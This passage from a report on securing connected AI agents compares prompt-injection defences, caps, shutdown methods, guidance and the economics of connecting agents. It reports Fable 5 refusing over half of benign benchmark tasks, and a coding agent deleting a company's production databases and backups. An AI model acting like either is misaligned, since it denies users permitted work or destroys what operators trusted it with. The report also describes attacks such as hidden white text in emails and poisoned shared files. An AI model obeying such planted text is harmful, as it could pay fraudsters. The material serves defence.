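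Giving each agent ordinary CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, and every attack that still succeeded was a case of boundary laundering. With multi-CaMeL, no attack succeeded on any model, so its additional benefit on this benchmark was only 0.2 percentage points on average.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call the performance loss modest for the strongest models, which is rather generous, since Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 each lost about 20 points on one of the two benchmarks. Fable 5's office results are hard to interpret. By the study's count, it refused 52 of the 97 tasks, perhaps because they resembled a security test, although they contained no attack. On the other 45, its success rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

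On the equipment tasks, ordinary CaMeL lowered scores by 21.6 points on average, and splitting the messages with multi-CaMeL lowered them by another 3.2. The planning model has to write its program before it sees any results, so it can't add a step when a result is unexpected. A control against attackers can therefore help ordinary mistakes spread. In some runs, an agent couldn't find data for the right machine or dates and returned data for similar ones, and the program continued as if it were the data requested.

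Developers also have to describe in advance the format of every tool's results. They only have to do this once, but it may be a lot of work for a company with hundreds of older tools.

With GPT-5.5, CaMeL lowered the office results by 20.6 points and didn't reduce successful attacks, because none had succeeded without it. CaMeL may still be useful, since the benchmark used existing attacks that nobody had adapted to the model, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers had some success against every leading model. But a company would be accepting the loss in exchange for protection against attacks that this test didn't include.

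The manufacturer might lose less than these models did, because its refunds always follow the same few steps. A programmer could write and test a single refund program, while the models in the benchmarks had to write a new program for each task.

### Filters and structural limits compared

The 23–94% of attacks that got past NeMo and the 0% that got past multi-CaMeL aren't directly comparable, because the two studies used different attacks. Multi-CaMeL has no specific defense against a flood of unanswered tasks, and NeMo wasn't tested on MultiAgentDojo. This problem is common in the field. *SoK* (2026), a review of multi-agent security, found that 39 of 44 works compare two or more conditions. But the benchmarks it examines use different formats for tasks and attacks, so researchers can't move a test from one to another without extra software.

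The better argument for structural limits is that they don't depend on recognising an attack. An attacker may get a hostile email past a filter by rewording it, but can't fit a paragraph into a field that accepts only six digits. The protection still depends on the software that enforces it. CaMeL's interpreter can miss some cases where untrusted data influences a value indirectly, by determining which branch of a program sets it. Multi-CaMeL uses an extended version of the same interpreter and has the same weakness.

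Its tests also cover only agents under an orchestrator, without peer-to-peer messages, shared memory, or any of the extra rules that CaMeL can apply to tool calls. Ilia Shumailov helped design CaMeL and worked on the study, so an independent test would be useful.

### Caps, timeouts and shutdown

Caps limit the damage when the other controls fail. The settings in this table are invented examples for a refund system in which a normal case takes ten messages.

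| Limit | What still passes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20 messages per case | A fraud that takes the usual ten | Employees finish the complicated cases |
| 30 minutes per case | A quick fraud | Cases that wait for a slow bank fail |
| Five open tasks per supplier | A flood from many supplier accounts | Busy suppliers have to wait |
| 5,000 euros in refunds per supplier per day | One false claim for 1,840 euros | Some genuine refunds arrive a day late |

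Li and colleagues recommend similar measures against two of their attacks: a quota on unanswered tasks for each user, a limit on how deeply agents may delegate, and a check for circular chains of agents. They tested none of these. A counter should work reliably against a simple loop, but the right limit is harder to set. Legitimate tasks fail if it's too low, and the loop uses a lot of tokens before it ends if it's too high.

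An attacker can also trigger a cap on purpose. If the manufacturer limits total refunds to 100,000 euros a day across all suppliers, a burst of false claims could use up the limit and hold back other suppliers' refunds. Separate limits for each supplier confine most of that damage to the supplier making the false claims.

A cancellation over A2A may fail or come too late, so the manufacturer would do better to stop a chain by withdrawing permission at the payment step. If its authorisation server stops issuing refund tokens, the agents can keep exchanging messages but can't get permission for new payments. The server should also cancel tokens it has already issued, if the payment firm supports this.

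Sending approved refunds to the bank once a day would give employees several hours to notice a problem, but suppliers would wait longer for their money. When the system restarts after a shutdown, it also needs a record of which refunds already went through, or it may pay some of them twice. A case number that the bank accepts only once would prevent these duplicate payments.

### Guidance from OWASP and Singapore

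OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, released one for AI agents in December 2025. Two of its ten entries concern communication. As TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises them, ASI07 covers agent messages that lack authentication or protection, so an attacker can impersonate an agent or inject instructions. ASI08 covers errors that spread from one agent through connected workflows.

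Aikido, a security company, lists four measures against ASI07: mutual TLS, signed messages, protection against old messages being resent, and authenticated discovery. These stop outsiders from forging or altering messages, but they don't stop the dishonest supplier.

OWASP's launch post (2025) says the risks on its list "are not theoretical". The post cites real incidents for some entries, such as an attack on Gemini's memory, but none for ASI07 or ASI08.

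Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) presents it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind for companies. The government updated it on 20 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) lists the framework's four parts: assess and limit the risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls, and enable users to act responsibly.

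Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary but that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework also applies to companies that use someone else's agents, so the manufacturer would still be covered if it rented the payments agent.

The advice in both documents is sensible, but it isn't evidence that a particular control works. Researchers have measured some of the controls in this section much better than others.

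| Control | Recommended by | Measured effect in a multi-agent system |
|---|---|---|
| Signed messages and mutual TLS | Aikido, for ASI07 | None in these studies |
| Separate teams | AppOmni | None in these studies |
| Quotas and loop checks | Li and colleagues | None in these studies |
| Text filter at the edge | Not a main recommendation of these sources | 23–94% of four kinds of attack still succeeded |
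| Instructions kept apart from data | Peters-Gill and colleagues | None of 4,745 attacks succeeded, and models completed 8 to 54 points fewer tasks |

Slow attacks are the least tested. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, sorted 116 papers by the part of a system they concern and by how quickly an attack takes effect. Seven of the 28 categories had no published defence, including three with documented attacks. Chu did the sorting alone, so the exact counts are uncertain.

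None of the benchmarks in the survey tested attacks that carry over from one session to another. The manufacturer therefore can't use them to find out which control works best when a supplier gets a false bank account into the shared file and an agent reads it three months later. It can at least have the file record where each line came from, and block agents from paying any account they found only in that file.

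## Deciding whether to connect two agents

Controls limit what can happen over a connection, but the manufacturer first has to decide whether to connect the two agents at all. People who sell, build and test these systems give conflicting advice.

### Four views

Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, argues for connecting agents widely in *Unlocking the Advantages of A2A*. It expects agents that exchange information to improve work "across a number of operational domains". In its examples, agents reroute deliveries when a delay looks likely and handle extra cases as a business grows. Workday describes what agents could do but gives no measured results. Its argument is most plausible for work that crosses departments, where a request often waits until somebody forwards it. A2A's hosts also say it reduces integration work.

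Aaron Costello, who got one ServiceNow agent to recruit another, argues in AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* that communication between agents should stay off until a customer switches it on. ServiceNow left it on by default, which AdExchanger considers partly reasonable because specialised agents can take on bigger jobs together. Costello also believes that only keeping a person in the loop would fix the problem, which would mean less automation. That seems too pessimistic, since the three-field format keeps planted text out without anyone reading the messages.

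Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, used to advise companies to keep to one agent. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) imagines two agents building a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One draws a background that looks like Super Mario, and the other makes a bird that doesn't match it. Giving both agents the full task doesn't solve this, because neither sees the other's choices as it works. Yan concludes that agents should share their complete histories, and that the simplest way is to have one agent do everything in order.

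Ten months later, Yan relaxed the rule. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) reports that Cognition now uses several agents on one task, but mostly lets only one make changes while the others advise or review. One agent reviews Devin's code without having seen the conversation behind it. It finds two bugs per proposed change on average, and about 58% of them are severe.

That count doesn't show how many bugs the reviewer misses. Yan argues that two agents on the same model share fewer biases than one might expect, because each works from different context. The exam studies described earlier found that models share many mistakes. Both could be true if fresh context helps a reviewer catch oversights but not errors caused by gaps in the model's training.

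Cognition also lets a manager agent divide a large job among several Devins. Getting this to work was harder than expected, partly because the manager agents gave overly detailed instructions with limited context about the code. Yan still calls free-form networks of negotiating agents "mostly a distraction".

The fourth view is that agents bring little new risk. In a trade-press opinion piece, *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, Cosgrove (2026) argues that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. If so, a company should mainly clean up its access rights, which it ought to do anyway.

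Kairinos, in *AI agents create new risks requiring continuous monitoring and oversight*, disagrees and points to an incident at Meta in which an engineer followed an agent's advice on an internal forum, exposing sensitive user data to unauthorised engineers for over two hours. The agent needed no privileged access because the engineer trusted its answer and acted on it. IT Brew's *How IT pros should think of AI security risk* leaves open whether agents pose a new risk or more of a known one.

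### Where the views conflict

Much of the disagreement concerns facts that a company can check in its own systems.

| View | What has to be true | How a company could check |
|---|---|---|
| Connect widely | The connection saves more than its messages and mistakes cost | Run the same cases with and without it |
| Connect by choice | Software creates connections that staff don't know about | Compare the live connections with those that staff can name |
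| Keep one agent | Agents lose important context when they hand over work | Give the same cases to one agent and to a group |
| Fix access rights | Those rights already limit what an outsider can bring about | Plant a harmless instruction and see how far it gets |

The refund system shows that the argument about inherited access is incomplete. Connecting the intake agent to the payments agent through the orchestrator changes neither agent's access rights, and the payments agent could already issue refunds. But now anyone who can email the company may be able to influence those refunds, which a list of access rights wouldn't show. Access rights determine how much an agent can lose, but the likelihood of a loss also depends on who can get a message to that agent.

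Yan's 2025 advice also conflicts with the security advice. If agents shared their complete histories, the payments agent would learn about the credit note that the intake agent left out of its summary, but it would also read the dishonest supplier's white text. The manufacturer has to decide which problem is worse for each connection, and for payments it is probably the white text. Yan's later rule fits the refund system better, because only the payments agent makes changes.

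### Counting the paths to harm

A company can examine its connections by listing the agents that read text from outsiders, the agents that can do serious harm, and every route from the first group to the second. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agents Are Here. Security Must Be an Accelerator for AI Transformation* gives the example of a research agent that reads a malicious web page and passes the page's instructions to a trusted financial agent.

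In the refund system, the intake agent reads emails from outsiders and the payments agent can send money. The table compares three ways of organising the work and counts only routes that don't pass through the same agent twice.

| Arrangement | Routes from an email to a payment | Handoffs on the shortest route | Connections into the payments agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with every permission | 1, inside the agent | 0 | None |
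| Four agents, centralised | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Four agents, peer-to-peer | 5 | 1 | 3 |

With four peers, an email's content can reach the payments agent by five routes: directly, through the records agent, through the orchestrator, or through both of them in either order. With ten peers, there are 109,601 routes between any two agents, but that doesn't make a ten-peer system 100,000 times as dangerous as a centralised one.

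The last column is more useful for planning because a strict check on every connection into the payments agent covers every route to it, however many there are. That means checking one connection with an orchestrator, or nine in a group of ten peers.

The list should also include less obvious routes, such as the shared supplier file. If the ledger copies descriptions from suppliers' invoices, the records agent reads text from outsiders too, which adds another route to the centralised system.

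Each kind of harm needs its own count. For a leak of confidential data, the route starts at the agent that reads the data and ends at one that can send it outside the company. In the refund case, that route runs from the records agent through the orchestrator to the rented payments agent.

A fixed list of agents also goes out of date almost immediately, according to Infosecurity Magazine, which advises companies to keep looking for new agents and to record whether each one can communicate with others.

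### Why one agent isn't automatically safer

A single agent with every permission gives an attacker the shortest path, because it can read a planted instruction and issue a refund itself, without sending a message that anyone could check.

Excessive access can also cause harm without an attacker. In April 2026, a coding agent using an access token with too many permissions deleted PocketOS Software's production databases in nine seconds, and the backups were lost too, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). This case supports Cosgrove's view, since narrower access would have prevented the damage and no second agent was involved.

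Splitting the work between two agents can lower the risk, but only if something enforces the boundary between them. In the malware tests by Lupinacci and colleagues, giving command-line access to a second agent instead of the first increased the risk when the first agent could ask the second to run a command. It lowered the risk when the second agent's tool accepted little more than a computer's address.

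The manufacturer's separation of email and payments therefore achieves little without the fixed message fields and the ledger check.

### A break-even calculation

In this invented example, a company handles 10,000 cases a month, and connecting two agents saves $4 per case but costs $0.60 per case in extra computation. The net gain is 10,000 × ($4.00 − $0.60) = $34,000 a month.

Suppose the connection could also cause a loss of $2 million. If *p* is the chance of that loss in any month, the connection pays on average only if *p* × $2,000,000 is less than $34,000:

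*p* < 34,000 / 2,000,000 = 1.7%

That is about one such loss every five years. If a cap on payments and some approvals reduce the gain to $28,000 and the possible loss to $200,000, the limit rises to 14%, or about one loss every seven months.

| | Without restrictions | With restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Net gain per month | $34,000 | $28,000 |
| Possible loss | $2,000,000 | $200,000 |
| Break-even chance per month | 1.7% | 14% |
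| Average result if the chance is 0.1% | $32,000 | $27,800 |
| Average result if the chance is 1% | $14,000 | $26,000 |
| Average result if the chance is 5% | −$66,000 | $18,000 |

The restrictions cost $6,000 a month and are worth it if the monthly chance of a loss is above about 0.33%, or one loss in 25 years. This assumes the restrictions make a loss smaller but no less likely. If they also prevent some losses, they are worth it at an even lower chance.

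The gain should include only what the connection adds to the best alternative. If a single agent could save $3 per case for $0.15 in computation, it would net $28,500 a month, and the connection would add only $5,500. The connection would then be worthwhile only if it raised the monthly chance of the $2 million loss by less than about 0.28 percentage points.

Ordinary mistakes reduce the gain too. If the company handles 10,000 cases a month, and the connection makes another 0.5% of them go wrong at a cost of $100 each to fix, it loses $5,000 a month. A trial of a few weeks can measure this loss much more easily than the chance of a rare, large one.

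An unused connection brings no gain, so any risk it adds is too much. This is the best argument for Costello's opt-in rule, since a company would switch on only the connections it has a use for.

The calculation uses averages, but a $2 million loss might put a small company out of business before later gains could offset it. For such a company, a cap on the possible loss is more important than the expected profit.

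### What companies report about gains

Published surveys don't help much with the $4. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people, conducted for the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. Among respondents from companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their company was scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies, the share stayed at 22%.

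But only 37% of respondents attributed any of their company's EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes) to AI, about the same share as a year before. About one in five said operating costs limited their company's use of AI, so the $0.60 in the calculation matters too.

The 6% of respondents who reported the largest benefits were 2.7 times as likely as the others to be scaling agents for work other than coding. But that group has only 92 people. Their companies also spent more on AI and redesigned their work more often, so the agents may not explain the larger benefits.

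The survey covers all uses of AI and doesn't separate companies whose agents communicate with each other from those whose agents don't. The flat profit figure therefore doesn't prove that connecting agents is unprofitable, but it's a good reason to doubt promises like Workday's until a company has measured its own results.

### How little a clean record proves

The chance of a large loss is even harder to estimate. Suppose the company runs the connection for a year and has no large loss. If the risk is the same every month, it could still be as high as 22% a month, because a risk of that size would produce a year with no large loss about 5% of the time.

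The company would need about 175 months without a loss, or more than 14 years, to show with the same confidence that the chance is below 1.7%, but only 20 months to show that it is below 14%. Limiting the possible loss therefore also makes it much easier to find out whether the connection is worth having.

Even within 20 months, the company will probably change models and attackers will try new methods, so the early months may be of little help in predicting the later ones.

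Laboratory tests can't supply the missing information either. They measure how often attempted attacks succeed, but the company also needs to know how often people will try and how much money they could take.

In principle, companies could pool their experience, as insurers do for other risks. If 175 similar companies each had one month without a loss, together they would have as much evidence as one company collects in 14 years.

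### Incident counts and insurance claims

*AI Agents Are Getting Phished* (Hinton, 2026) reports on a survey of 501 IT and security managers at US companies with 1,000 to 10,000 employees. In the previous 12 months, 77% of them had seen an agent act on malicious, misleading or unauthorised content, and 57% had a confirmed case. IRONSCALES, which sells email security, commissioned the survey.

At a steady rate, 57% a year is about 7% a month, four times the 1.7% limit. But the survey counts incidents, not losses, and its definition of an incident is broad. It also covers all of a company's agents, not one connection. Even if all those incidents had come from the connection in the calculation, that connection would still pay for itself as long as fewer than about one in four cost $2 million. Most incidents surely cost far less than $2 million.

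Insurance claims make the risk look much smaller. Allianz's *AI Risk* reports few confirmed losses from AI, but also a large "grey area" in which nobody can prove whether AI was involved. Hinton (2026) adds in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* that AI isn't among the top 20 causes in claims data, and that most insurers aren't set up to track it. If the dishonest supplier got its refund, an insurer might well record the case as ordinary fraud.

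The same article cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology count of reported AI incidents, which rose from 179 in 2023 to 453 in 2025. Companies also used far more AI in 2025, so the risk per system could have gone up or down. Calculating a loss rate requires both the number of losses and the number of systems that could have had one.

Allianz also describes a loss that the break-even calculation leaves out. A large retailer used AI for forecasting, stock and warehouses on a platform that had an outage. Its distribution centres had to switch to paper and sent out wrong products. AI hadn't caused the outage, but the retailer's dependence on AI made the loss worse. A company that connects its agents should therefore add the cost of working without them for a few days to the calculation.

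Insurers find the risk hard to price. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* attributes this partly to a lack of historical claims data. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) proposes that insurers work from scenarios instead, as they did in the early years of cyber insurance. They would examine what authority a company has given its agents, which approvals it requires and which systems the agents can change. A company that has counted its paths would already have most of these answers, because they also identify the harmful end of each path.

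Pooling works less well if many companies have losses at the same time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, warns that this could happen because so many agents depend on a few model providers. In that case, 175 companies with a quiet month might all have been lucky for the same reason. The publisher insures agents, so it benefits when others take the risk seriously, but the statistical point is sound.

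Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* cites a report that found more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents may lie in conventional policies not designed for them. Many of these policies neither include nor exclude losses caused by agents, so a company may not know whether it is covered until it makes a claim.

Insurance can reduce the loss in the calculation, though perhaps not by much. Infosecurity Magazine's article on insurance gives the example of a $5 million policy that pays at most $500,000 for an AI claim. That would leave $1.5 million of the $2 million loss uninsured and raise the break-even chance only from 1.7% to about 2.3%, before counting the premium. The policy might also pay nothing, because cyber policies are usually written for attacks by intruders, and an agent that pays the wrong supplier has used its own valid login.
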